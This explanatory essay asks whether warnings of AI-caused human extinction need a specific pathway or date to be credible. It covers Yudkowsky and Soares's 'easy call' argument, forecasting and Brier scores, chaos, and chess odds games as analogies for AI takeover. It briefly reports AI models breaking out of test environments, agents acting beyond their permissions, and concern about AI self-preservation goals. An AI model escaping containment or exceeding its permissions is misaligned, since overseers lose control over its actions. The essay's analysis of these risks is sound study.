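# Must AI extinction risk follow a specific predicted pathway or date to be credible?

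## What is being predicted, and what do critics say is missing?

Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers predict that a machine far more capable than people would kill everyone. Those most convinced of this tend not to say how or in what year it would happen, and many critics think a prediction without those details deserves little belief. The complaint goes back at least to 2023, when industry figures signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The New York Times observed at the time that researchers "sometimes stop short of explaining how that would happen", a line that opens The Week's *How could AI cause human extinction?*

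The argument reached a mass audience after Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had spent about three years on the early stages of training AI models, most of that time at Anthropic's rival OpenAI. He wrote that people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of ...". *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The public had some reason to listen, since both companies had disclosed over the summer that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems.

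Two Anthropic employees then publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he added that current models do not pose this threat and that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. According to Fortune (2026), Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote that AI developers "believe their technology could cause human extinction".

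None of them explained how the extinction would happen. Coxon conceded that he needed to work on explaining how AI would end humanity, and added, in a post that the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) quotes, "Unfortunately it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios". A CNN reporter, in a story that Scripps News carried, asked how computer software would kill 8.3 billion people in a decade. Nate Soares, one of the best-known advocates of the extinction thesis, treated the details as irrelevant, arguing that an AI that had improved itself far enough would use methods nobody has thought of.

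Some of the criticism that followed was about company conduct. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, called Coxon's post vague and short of proof, but much of what she wanted was evidence of misconduct, such as e-mails, screenshots and the names of leaders who should step down. It is fair to ask this of someone who accuses his employers of recklessness. Such evidence would show whether two companies had behaved badly, but not whether a superintelligence would kill everyone.

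### The claim

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, make the boldest version of the prediction. The central claim of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), is that if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" builds an artificial superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI", then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Lawfare quotes the sentence in full.

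On this view, it makes no difference who builds superintelligence, so a careful company is no safer than a careless one. But the claim would not cover a superintelligence built in a quite different way or after a large advance in understanding. The word "remotely" leaves unclear how large a difference would count, and a defender could stretch it after the fact. Yudkowsky and Soares also make no prediction for a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. As Adler points out in a review that shares the book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, superintelligence won't kill everyone if progress tapers off first.

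A forecaster can commit to an outcome, to a pathway (the sequence of events that leads to it) and to a date. Yudkowsky and Soares commit only to an outcome. Their book contains a story in which an AI wipes out humanity, but they offer it as an illustration and warn that the real course of events would differ. They think superintelligence is possible and that people are on course to build it, but they don't say when.

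Others in this dispute differ in whether they specify a date or a pathway. Coxon and Hubinger named a period but no pathway. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the mathematicians Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman, describes scenarios in which all or almost all humans die, without naming a period, and presents them as possibilities that people can work to avoid. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit, helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario with a date in its title and a bioweapon in one of its endings. Some people who worry about extinction therefore do describe routes to it, though those who are surest of the outcome put the least weight on any particular route.

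The conditional form also affects how to read the numbers that circulate. Leaving aside any delay between building and dying, and any extinction that AI might cause by other means, the chance of extinction by a given year breaks into two factors:

P(extinction by year *t*) = P(someone builds superintelligence by year *t*) × P(extinction, given that someone builds it)

Yudkowsky and Soares put the last factor close to 1, while Hubinger's "more than 10% within the next decade" is an estimate of the whole product. Two people could both answer "10%" for different reasons. One might think superintelligence is unlikely within ten years but almost surely fatal, while the other might think it is almost sure to arrive but has a one in ten chance of being fatal. The distinction may also explain why Soares sounded milder in September than in the book. He told CNN that everyone dying, "like the last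 human drawing the last breath", was the most likely outcome. That is weaker than "will die", but in an interview about the actual future he had to allow for the chance that people stop.

### The terms

In this debate, a superintelligence is an AI that outperforms every human, and humanity collectively, at nearly all mental work, including science, engineering, strategy and persuasion. No such system exists, and neither camp claims one does. Coxon told CNN that there was "no risk of extinction" right now, because the most harm current models could do was to hack into something and damage infrastructure. The 2026 International AI Safety Report reached a similar view about loss of control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

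An agentic AI pursues a goal over many steps by acting in the world, whereas a plain chatbot only answers. An agent today is a program wrapped around a language model. The program prompts the model for the next step, carries it out with whatever tools it has, feeds the result back and repeats. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who thinks the September warnings were overblown, describes agents that run this way for days without supervision, under instructions never to give up. He considers this narrow kind of system the real hazard, while Yudkowsky and Soares see it as an early, weak example of the AI that worries them.

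Alignment means making an AI's goals and behaviour match what its developers or humanity intend. Misalignment is the failure to do so, and it doesn't require malice. A system is misaligned in the relevant sense if it pursues some other goal very competently and people are in the way.

"Current methods" start with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, which are initially set more or less at random. Developers feed it enormous quantities of text, and at each point it outputs a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that actually came next, so a confident wrong guess produces a large error and a confident right one almost none. An algorithm called gradient descent calculates which direction of change in each parameter would reduce the error,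 and adjusts them all slightly that way. Developers repeat this over trillions of words in a stage called pre-training, which Coxon worked on. They then shape the system's behaviour. Human raters or other AI models score its answers, or a program checks whether its code runs, and reinforcement learning adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers choose the data and the scoring, and training finds parameters that score well, but no programmer writes the finished system's goals into it.

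### Dead, collapsed or no longer in charge

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) calls "doom" a catch-all, and people who quote one another's odds of doom often mean different events. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three endpoints. Extinction means that every living human has died. Irreversible collapse means that humans may survive but have permanently lost the capacity to keep or rebuild a viable civilisation. Permanent disempowerment means that people have lost their influence over the long-term future and any realistic way of regaining it, though they may live in comfort.

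Extinction is much the hardest of these to bring about, because people live on every continent, in very different conditions, and some of them adapt. The AI researcher Toby Walsh, whose ranking of doomsday scenarios The Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?* summarises, estimates that the remaining nuclear stockpiles could kill roughly half of humanity, mostly through nuclear winter and famine. The CNN story, by contrast, treats nuclear weapons as generally understood to be capable of ending all human life. If Walsh is right, a nuclear war would leave about four billion people alive, and an AI that started one would not have caused extinction. A RAND researcher who looked for ways to cause extinction found at least one, and wrote about it in Scientific American. A few hundred megatons of especially potent greenhouse gases, less than the mass of plastic that humans make in a year,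 could leave the planet uninhabitable. But he also judged that none of the extinction scenarios he studied could come about by accident and that each would be immensely hard to carry out.

Evidence for one endpoint is therefore not evidence for another. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a catastrophe as a chain of steps: a hazardous AI process, real-world effects, large-scale spread, failed attempts to stop it, a civilisation-wide disaster, and finally the failure of survival or recovery. Each step has to be argued for separately. The break-outs of summer 2026 are good evidence about the beginning of the chain, because they show AI agents acting beyond their permissions, but they are no evidence about its end. Disempowerment may not involve most of these steps, since people could hand over decisions gradually without any disaster.

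Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that September, distinguished loss of control from mass death more clearly than most. If people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he wrote, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it". He was more guarded about what follows, writing that "most people could die". Yudkowsky and Soares have to defend the further claim that losing control would lead to everyone's death, and someone might accept everything they say about control and still doubt that claim.

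### A route, a date, a test

Most critics of the extinction claim ask for one or more of three things. One is a specific account of how AI would cause extinction. Eric Xing, who studies machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University and holds a doctorate in microbiology, told CNN that lawmakers need a chain of physical evidence. Given a specific account, biologists can judge whether a proposed virus would work, and engineers can judge whether a proposed factory could exist. In Information Age's *How would AI actually kill all humans?*, Walsh complains that appeals to methods beyond human imagination can't be checked this way, and he ranks "We'll never know" as the vaguest and least probable of his five scenarios.

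Critics also ask for a date, or at least a timetable. A forecaster who never names one can postpone the event for ever without admitting a mistake. CNN drew a comparison with Elon Musk's promise to put people on Mars in five to seven years, which anybody can check against his company's progress so far (it has no working vehicle or lander yet). Coxon did give dates, but his critics still asked how the deaths would happen. He gave the end of the decade as the date for extinction, and a nearer date for danger and loss of control. He later told the Wall Street Journal that things could be "out of control already" by the end of 2027, and in November he gave AFP the same deadline for highly dangerous systems, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

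Finally, critics ask for a test, meaning an observation that people could make before a superintelligence exists and that would count against the claim. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told CNN that without falsifiability a scientific claim comes to resemble a religious one. A claim can meet one of these demands without meeting the others. For example, a novelist could supply a route and a date without making the story testable in advance.

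### Who stands where

Yudkowsky, Soares and MIRI hold that extinction is close to certain if the condition is met. A larger and more varied group thinks the risk is substantial but the outcome is uncertain. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, puts the risk between 10% and 20%. Yoshua Bengio, another founder of the field, warned in 2023 that "Once we have machines that have a self-preservation goal, we are in trouble", as Inquirer's *Will AI really destroy humanity?* reported. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith split the case for danger into separate premises about capable, goal-directed systems that seek power, and any of these premises could be false. Some critics come close to this group's view. In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the reviewer grants that a superintelligence could probably kill us, but faults the book for leaving several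 of its other premises unstated and undefended.

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded the AI start-up Mechanize, do not accept that the evidence about today's training methods supports the conclusion Yudkowsky and Soares draw from it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to forecasting such an event at all, because they see no sound basis for assigning it a probability. Others dismiss the idea as silly. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on frontier risk, told the Associated Press that the arguments "don't really hold water" and called them sci-fi.

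*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast and to label each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal belief, a definition or a value. It found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two sides disagreed about forecasts and causes, but rarely about present facts. For example, Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, agree about the current state of the technology and both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Guests on one podcast are an unrepresentative sample, and the method captures only the reasons people give aloud.

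Across all the topics in the interviews, speakers stated about 95% of their forecasts outright but left about a third of their causal premises unspoken. So critics who complain that a confident prediction is missing its mechanism are probably right. But the same complaint would apply to optimists, since the figures cover both sides, and pessimists gave slightly more premises per conclusion on average.

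## Can an outcome be predictable when the route to it is not?

Yudkowsky and Soares answer critics who say their prediction lacks a mechanism by dividing questions about the future into easy calls, which a forecaster can answer with confidence, and hard calls, which nobody can. They consider it an easy call that everyone dies if somebody builds a superintelligence with current methods, and a hard call how and when that happens. Quirk quotes their starting examples in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*. Anyone can predict that a lottery player's ticket will lose without foreseeing how she will choose her numbers or which numbers will come up. Similarly, an ice cube dropped into hot water will melt, even though nobody can calculate where each of its molecules will be ten minutes later.

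Adler explains that an easy call predicts the state a system will settle into, whichever path it takes. Yudkowsky and Soares treat their own extinction story this way. In *One Extinction Scenario*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they accept that a few plausible choices are enough to make any particular story very unlikely. But they write that an outcome is often "more predictable than the pathway, because many paths lead to the same destination".

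The lottery ticket and the ice are undisputed examples of a predictable outcome with an unpredictable route. People disagree about whether the fate of humanity is another, and the answer depends on why the outcome is predictable in the first two cases.

### A chess result without the moves

Chess gives the clearest numbers. The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, gives each player a rating and turns the gap between two ratings into an expected score for the weaker player:

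E = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. If the players have equal ratings, the weaker player's expected score E becomes simply each player's expected score, 1/2. With a gap of 400 points, E is 1/11, or about 0.09, and with a gap of 800 points it is 1/101, or roughly one point from a hundred games. At a gap of 800 points, a spectator who knows only the ratings can be nearly sure who will win before the game starts, but can't predict the twentieth move, because anyone who could reliably predict the stronger player's moves could also play them.

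Confidence in chess forecasts comes from players' past results. Chess federations raise or lower a player's rating according to how far their results differ from the expected score, so the rating summarizes many earlier games under the same rules. If players with an 800-point advantage often lost, the rating gap would shrink until the forecasts were accurate.

The stronger side doesn't have to be better at everything. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes a blocked position in which White has extra pieces that can't achieve anything. A person can see that it is a draw. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, rates it as clearly winning for White until its search reaches the point where the game would end under the rule limiting play to fifty moves without progress. People who can spot the draw still lose to Stockfish in ordinary games.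 A superintelligence might likewise win despite having odd blind spots.

### Stories and routes

Suppose a story about the end of humanity has ten steps, and each has a 70% chance of happening given that the earlier ones did. Every step is more likely than not, but the whole story has only about a 3% chance (0.7^10). Adding detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true. Showing that one scenario is improbable therefore doesn't show that extinction is improbable, since other scenarios could end the same way.

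The calculation is different for separate routes to the same end. If five independent routes each have a 5% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. With fifty such routes, it is about 92%. Quirk thinks readers of the book may miss this because they focus on how implausible one scenario is, when only one of many has to work.

This result depends heavily on the routes being independent. If all five succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one succeeds is still only 5%. Most real cases lie in between. Suppose every route requires an AI that wants people out of the way, the chance of such an AI is 25%, and each route would then have an independent 20% chance of working. Any single route still has a 5% chance. The chance that at least one of the five succeeds is 0.25 × (1 − 0.8^5), or about 17%, and adding more such routes cannot raise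 it above 25%.

Making the extinction claim close to certain therefore requires an argument for what the routes have in common, not a longer list of ways to kill people. Quirk, for example, agrees that a superintelligence could defeat humanity but is less persuaded that it would decide to, and listing more weapons would not affect that doubt.

Multiplying the probabilities of each step in a scenario can also favour pessimists. Somebody who thinks survival requires ten things to go right, each with a 70% chance, will put survival at about 3%. The small probability goes to whichever outcome needs the long chain of events, and multiplication can't determine which outcome that is.

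### Explaining an outcome without its history

Philosophers have described this kind of reasoning outside the context of AI. Elliott Sober named one version in a 1983 paper, "Equilibrium Explanation". An equilibrium explanation shows that an outcome would have followed from a wide range of starting points, so the particular events that led to it, which an ordinary causal explanation would trace, hardly matter.

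Sober's example was the biologist Ronald Fisher's account of why many species have about as many males as females. Suppose females are scarce. Every offspring has one mother and one father, so the average female has more offspring than the average male. Parents who tend to produce daughters therefore have more grandchildren, and the tendency spreads, making females more common until the advantage disappears. When males are scarce, the reverse happens. A biologist can therefore predict the ratio without knowing what it was a thousand generations ago.

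Fisher's argument is much better than a list of ways to reach an even sex ratio, because he identified a force that corrects any departure from it. But the argument holds only under certain conditions, so the even ratio is not a law of nature. In 1967 William Hamilton showed that where brothers compete to mate with their own sisters, as they do in some parasitic wasps, mothers do best by producing far more daughters than sons.

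In "The Theory of Complex Phenomena" (1964), the economist Friedrich Hayek defended a weaker kind of prediction, which he called pattern prediction. He argued that nobody can gather enough data about an economy or an ecosystem to predict particular events in it, but that a theory may still let people predict what kind of pattern will appear if certain general conditions hold. For example, nobody can use Darwin's theory to predict which species will evolve next, but the theory would be refuted if horses suddenly began to bear winged foals. Hayek accepted that pattern predictions rule out fewer possibilities than ordinary predictions and are harder to refute.

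Hayek and Sober give Yudkowsky and Soares good grounds for not specifying the route to extinction, but less support for their confidence in that outcome. Fisher and Darwin had many populations to compare, whereas human extinction would be a single event, and there can be only one first superintelligence.

### Accidents nobody listed

People who run dangerous machinery also can't list every route to an accident. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a relief valve stuck open, an indicator light led the operators to think it had closed, and they cut back the emergency cooling water that the reactor needed. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some such combination of failures is bound to occur eventually in any system whose parts interact in complicated ways and where one failure quickly sets off another. Nobody can tell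 beforehand which combination it will be. Perrow called these accidents normal because they follow from the way the system is built.

There is a respectable precedent for predicting trouble without specifying how it will happen. But Perrow argued that accidents would happen, not that any given one would be the worst possible. At Three Mile Island, for example, about half the reactor core melted, but the containment building held and nobody died in the accident.

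The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, traced sequences of failures and estimated that a core would melt about once in every 20,000 years of reactor operation. A review group under the physicist Harold Lewis objected in 1978 that no list of sequences can be complete, which engineers call the completeness problem. Analysts can at most give good reasons to think that whatever they left out adds little to the risk.

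The later record suggests that omissions can be serious. By the time of the Fukushima disaster in 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,000 years in total. The study's rate implied fewer than one melted core in that time, but at least five had fully or partly melted: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. The comparison is rough, since the study covered only two American designs and the three Fukushima failures were not independent, because a single tsunami disabled all three reactors.

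Engineers respond to the completeness problem with safety margins and with several barriers that don't depend on knowing exactly what will go wrong. Finding that every item on a list of ways AI might kill everyone is blocked doesn't show that people are safe, because the list may be incomplete. But that possibility doesn't justify near certainty of disaster. An engineer who admits that her list is incomplete should raise her estimate of the risk, but how far depends on what else she knows about the plant.

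### Where the comparison is weak

The easy cases are predictable for different reasons. The lottery is predictable because every ticket has the same tiny chance of winning, the ice because physicists have a well-tested theory of heat, and chess because there is a record of past games. Nobody has a record of superintelligences or a comparable theory of how they behave.

Chess also has fixed rules, under which one side's win is the other's loss. The Elo formula gives the likely result of a game between two players, but not whether they will play. With AI, whether there is a contest at all depends on what the superintelligence wants. The real world's lack of fixed rules could also help the AI, since it could use means that people did not know were possible. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to the Aztecs facing guns.

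A defender might reply that a prediction of extinction is less specific than it sounds. *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* uses the word "antiprediction" for a claim that seems precise but is very broad. For example, "aliens won't have a sense of humour" sounds like a daring guess, but it only denies that aliens fall within the small part of the space of possible minds that contains humour. Similarly, perhaps humans survive in only a small part of the space of possible futures.

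The difficulty is how to count possible outcomes. The design of a lottery determines which outcomes are equally likely, but nobody has a comparable way to weigh possible minds or futures, and training doesn't pick a mind at random. A critic can just as well call extinction the narrow target, because it requires every one of more than eight billion people to die.

Even a well-founded easy call can fail. Quirk searched the book for the phrase "easy call" and found it applied to the lottery ticket, the defeat of humanity, and a prediction from 1972 that a flight attendant called Vesna Vulović would die in a plane crash. She survived, and Yudkowsky and Soares mention her as a ray of hope. Quirk complains that comparing the AI prediction with physics hints that it deserves the confidence we place in a natural law. That seems fair, since the AI case lacks a theory like the one that makes the ice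 example so certain.

### Chaos

Some researchers think the world is too chaotic for any intelligence to steer precisely. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. In pinball, for example, the uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk, so after 12 bounces an error the size of an atom has become as large as the disks (Heninger 2023). A player who knew the starting position a thousand times more precisely could predict only about four more bounces.

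Heninger and Johnson's *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023) concludes that even unlimited intelligence can't recover information that chaos has destroyed. Detailed weather simulations, for example, become useless after about ten days. If human brains are partly chaotic, a superintelligence may find people harder to manipulate than some writers assume. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) argues that, for this reason, no intelligence could plan the chain of events in one story, where an AI gets one person to use a slightly different tone of voice and this eventually leads to deadly nanofactories.

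The objection refutes the story, but AI Impacts acknowledges that few people's views depend on that story and that intelligence gives some advantage even under chaos. Readers who commented on *You can't predict a game of pinball*, the essay with the bouncing-ball calculation, pointed out that professional players catch the ball on the flippers and aim for the predictable ramps. In the longest reply, a reader argued that quick control can substitute for long-range prediction. A fusion reactor's control system holds a chaotic plasma in place by reacting fast, even though the system isn't very smart. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* added that a good planner would choose plans that don't rely on predicting the unpredictable.

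According to *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, if the argument worked, it would also show that humans can't plan. The important question is how much of the world's predictable structure remains undiscovered. Nobody knows, but it would be odd if people had already found nearly all of it.

Chaos is a bigger problem for human forecasters. Heninger and Johnson note that in simple chaotic systems the long-run statistics remain predictable even when particular events do not. Nobody can forecast the temperature in London on a given day next July, but it will almost certainly be warmer than in January. This fits what Yudkowsky and Soares mean by an easy call. Other chaotic systems are multistable, meaning they can settle into quite different patterns depending on how they start, so their outcome is a hard call too.

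The future after superintelligence might have one stable state that includes people and another that doesn't. If small differences in an AI's design determined which one came about, nobody could predict the outcome. So Yudkowsky and Soares have to maintain that almost every starting point current methods can produce leads to the state without people.

### Playing without a queen

Another objection is that, although a superintelligence would be far more skilled, humanity starts with nearly all the resources. One participant in the pinball discussion compared this to the board game Go, where even an infinitely intelligent player loses to an average one who receives enough extra stones. Chess players can test the idea by playing a strong program that starts with pieces missing, which is called "giving odds". Several people have trained versions of Leela Chess Zero, a neural network program,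 to play this way, independently of the main project.

The results have surprised the people involved. The queen is the most powerful piece, and players normally resign if they lose it for nothing. But in blitz, where each player has only a few minutes for the whole game, a human needs nearly the strength of an international master (one rank below grandmaster) to break even against the program without its queen, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, drew a match against the program without its queen in even faster games. He lost blitz matches by 14 to 2 when it played without a knight and by 9.5 to 4.5 when it played without a rook, according to Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. In a public challenge described in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), the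 program played without its queen and its opponents played without a knight. Of the several grandmasters who tried, only Jeffery Xiong came out ahead, by 20 games to 14.

Much of this depends on how long the humans have to think. In Jerusalem they had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, while the program played at blitz pace, mostly without a rook. It won 18 of the 31 rook-odds games, drew 8 and lost 5, against opponents with an average rating of 2166. Under the Elo formula, that 71% score implies an advantage of about 155 points, or a playing strength of 2321. In blitz against top grandmasters, also without a rook, its strength had been 2909, so the humans' extra thinking time reduced it by nearly 600 points.

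*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of many online chess games played with various handicaps, warns that its figures probably overstate the program's strength, because people tend to stop or choose a harder setting once they start winning, and they copy the program's quick pace. In the discussion below it, someone who had played perhaps fifteen normal games of chess reported beating the program when it lacked both bishops and both knights. This player kept exchanging pieces until the program had few moves left to choose from, which made its skill at finding good moves less useful.

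These games weaken the assumption that a large material advantage makes people safe, because the advantage needed was larger than experienced players had expected. They also weaken arguments from intelligence alone, because a weaker player with a big enough handicap and enough time to think does beat a much stronger one. To predict the winner, a forecaster has to know how much skill a given handicap offsets.

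The people who run the Leela odds programs can measure this because those programs have played more than a million games. Kaufman reports in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* that having the white pieces, and so moving first, was worth 160 rating points to the program at queen odds. Nobody can make that calculation for a superintelligence facing the world's armies, factories and laboratories, and nobody knows how large the handicap would be. Another participant in the pinball discussion replied to the argument about Go stones that people who aren't worried about AI are trying to give it as many stones as they can.

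### Why the routes would have to meet

An unpredictable route is not evidence for any particular outcome. Nobody can predict every move of a chess game between unequal players or every turn of a tossed coin, but only the chess game has a likely outcome. A forecaster who doesn't specify the route needs a separate reason to think that most routes lead to the same outcome. Listing possible routes isn't enough, because they might all depend on the same mistaken assumption.

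The prediction about chess rests on a track record and the one about ice on a tested theory, but nobody has either for superintelligence. A prediction about superintelligence therefore has to rest on an argument like Fisher's, which identifies something that pushes towards the same result from many starting points and states the conditions under which it does so. Yudkowsky and Soares make this kind of argument when they claim that current methods would give a superintelligence goals its makers did not intend, and that almost any such goals would give it reason to act in ways that kill everyone. If either claim is wrong, human extinction is hard to predict.

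## Does a credible warning need a date?

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, largely drafted by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that uranium might make possible "extremely powerful bombs of a new type". The first one exploded in a test in New Mexico six years later. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Szilard in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from If Anyone Builds It, to explain why they give no date themselves. Szilard was the first person to predict nuclear chain reactions, but even he could not have told Roosevelt that a weapon would be ready to test in six years. They think the arrival date of superintelligence is hard to predict for the same reason.

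In their 1939 letter, Einstein and Szilard said that a nuclear chain reaction could almost certainly be achieved "in the immediate future", and physicists managed one in December 1942. They called the bomb "much less certain" and suspected that it would be too heavy for an aeroplane, so an enemy would have to bring it into port by boat. But their warning was credible because Szilard and others had found earlier in 1939 that splitting a uranium atom releases spare neutrons, which can go on to split more atoms. Any physicist who doubted this could repeat the experiment, so a date would have added little to the warning's credibility.

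Nobody has made a comparable measurement for superintelligence. In addition, Yudkowsky and Soares could choose Szilard as an example because he turned out to be right. Many people have given undated warnings that came to nothing, and few of them are famous.

### What would count as being wrong

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) distinguishes timeline predictions, which give a date for a milestone, from scenarios, which have the form "if this happens, that will follow". It accepts both as real predictions because each rules something out. For example, physicists predict that no perpetual-motion machine will ever work, though they don't know who will next try to build one or when.

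The dated claim "Someone will build a superintelligence by the end of 2030" will be false if nobody has built one by then. The conditional claim "If someone builds one with current methods, everyone will die" has no deadline, so years in which nobody does so don't count for or against it. It would be false only if someone built one that way and people survived.

Even a conditional claim needs some time limit. Without one, if a superintelligence had existed for twenty years and people were still alive, a defender could say that the deaths were still to come. The central sentence of Yudkowsky and Soares's book gives no interval between building a superintelligence and everyone dying. They could improve the claim by adding one, without predicting when anyone will build a superintelligence.

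### Why forecasters want a deadline

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent decades collecting experts' political forecasts and checking them against events. In a class that Edge (2015) published, he said that high-status pundits have learned to sound daring while leaving out the conditions, the time frame or the likelihood, so nobody can assess their accuracy.

One common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, shows why the time frame matters:

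score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is a perfect score and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who gives 90% to an event by the end of 2030 scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Without the deadline, nobody could ever record the 0.81, because the event could always still happen later. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* found that many past forecasts looking ten or more years ahead were too imprecise to judge.

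Yudkowsky and Soares do better than Tetlock's pundits, since they state a condition and a likelihood and omit only the time frame. Coxon gave a date, the end of 2027, but said only that things *could* be out of control by then, which is no easier to score than a prediction with no date. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* quotes Tetlock's joke about such words, that he can confidently forecast that aliens may attack the Earth tomorrow, and if they don't, he isn't wrong.

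No one can grade a single forecast, even one with a date and a probability, unless the probability was close to 0% or 100%. Wharton's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* describes a journalist who declared a forecast wrong because a law survived after forecasters had given it a 25% chance of surviving. But events with a 25% chance should happen about a quarter of the time, so checking a forecaster means collecting many of her predictions and comparing the probabilities she gave with how often the events happened. Nobody can do that with human extinction, so deadlines are most useful for the smaller predictions that a forecaster makes along the way.

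### Failed doomsdays and the doctor's warning

Harold Camping, a Californian radio preacher, announced that Judgment Day would fall on 21 May 2011. When the day passed, he said that a spiritual judgement had taken place and that the world would end on 21 October instead. Believers who don't name a date avoid this kind of public failure. A reader in a discussion on the blog Astral Codex Ten complained that warnings about general AI all resemble the Bible verse "But of that day and hour knoweth no man".

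Another reader answered that nobody can give a useful date for the next eruption of the Yellowstone supervolcano either. Geologists take that eruption seriously because Yellowstone has erupted before, but there is no such record for the Rapture. The comparison with failed doomsdays is therefore a reason to doubt predictions with poor grounds, whether or not they have dates. Every past prediction of human extinction has failed, but nobody would be alive to record one that had come true.

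The readers were discussing "Against the Generalized Anti-Caution Argument", an essay by the blog's author, Scott Alexander, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024) also carried. Alexander imagines a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. His doctor warns that 100 mg might not be safe, but he takes it and is fine. She gives the same warning at 250 mg and 500 mg, and he is fine both times. He concludes that she is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander argues that if something is bound to happen eventually, a safe outcome doesn't refute a warning that it might happen this time. He applies this to people who mock AI safety researchers for worrying about each new size of model.

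The doctor is right, but she knows that any drug becomes poisonous at some dose and is unsure only how large that dose is. AI researchers don't know whether AI has a comparable threshold at all, and the two sides disagree about whether it does. One reader objected that several of Alexander's examples assume the point in dispute.

The strength of her warning also matters. If she put the chance of death at 5% each time, she should have expected three safe doses in a row, since the chance of that was about 86% (0.95³). If she put it at 60% each time, the chance of three safe doses was only about 6% (0.4³), and the patient would have good reason to look for another doctor, though he should still be careful with 1,000 mg.

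### What ten quiet years would show

The same reasoning applies to years without a catastrophe. Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction over the next ten years at 10%, close to the figure Hubinger gave as a minimum. If the yearly risk *r* is constant, then (1 − *r*)^10 = 0.9, and *r* is about 1.05%. Suppose someone else puts the risk at 0.1% for the whole decade, and an onlooker starts out thinking that each of them is equally likely to be right. Ten years pass and everyone is still alive. Bayes' rule multiplies the onlooker's starting odds by the ratio of the chances that the two views gave to this outcome:

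odds after = 1 × (0.9 / 0.999) ≈ 0.90

After a quiet decade, the onlooker's confidence in the 10% view falls from 50% to about 47%. At that rate, it would take roughly 210 quiet years for that confidence to fall to 10%. The drop is small because both people expected a quiet decade, one with 90% confidence and the other with 99.9%. If the first person had instead put the risk at 90% for the decade, the onlooker's confidence in that view would have fallen from 50% to about 9%.

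A constant yearly risk is a poor model of AI because the systems change. A reader at Astral Codex Ten considered a different case, in which someone is 99% sure that an event will happen within 1,000 days and thinks each day equally likely. That person's confidence should fall slowly for most of the period and then sharply near the end. If the event hasn't happened, they should still be 98% sure after 500 days, but only about 50% sure after 990.

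The collapse in confidence depends on the forecast having an end date. Without one, the same person could stay 98% sure indefinitely, which is a good argument for asking forecasters to name a date.

Sometimes other evidence supplies the deadline. Alexander's essay used the example of Fidel Castro, whose death people predicted for years before it happened. Mortality tables show how surprising each further birthday is, so his being alive at 90 was no evidence that he was immortal, though being alive at 150 would have been. Nobody has a mortality table for civilisations that build AI, and one commenter noted that it isn't obvious whether to count years, computing power or training data.

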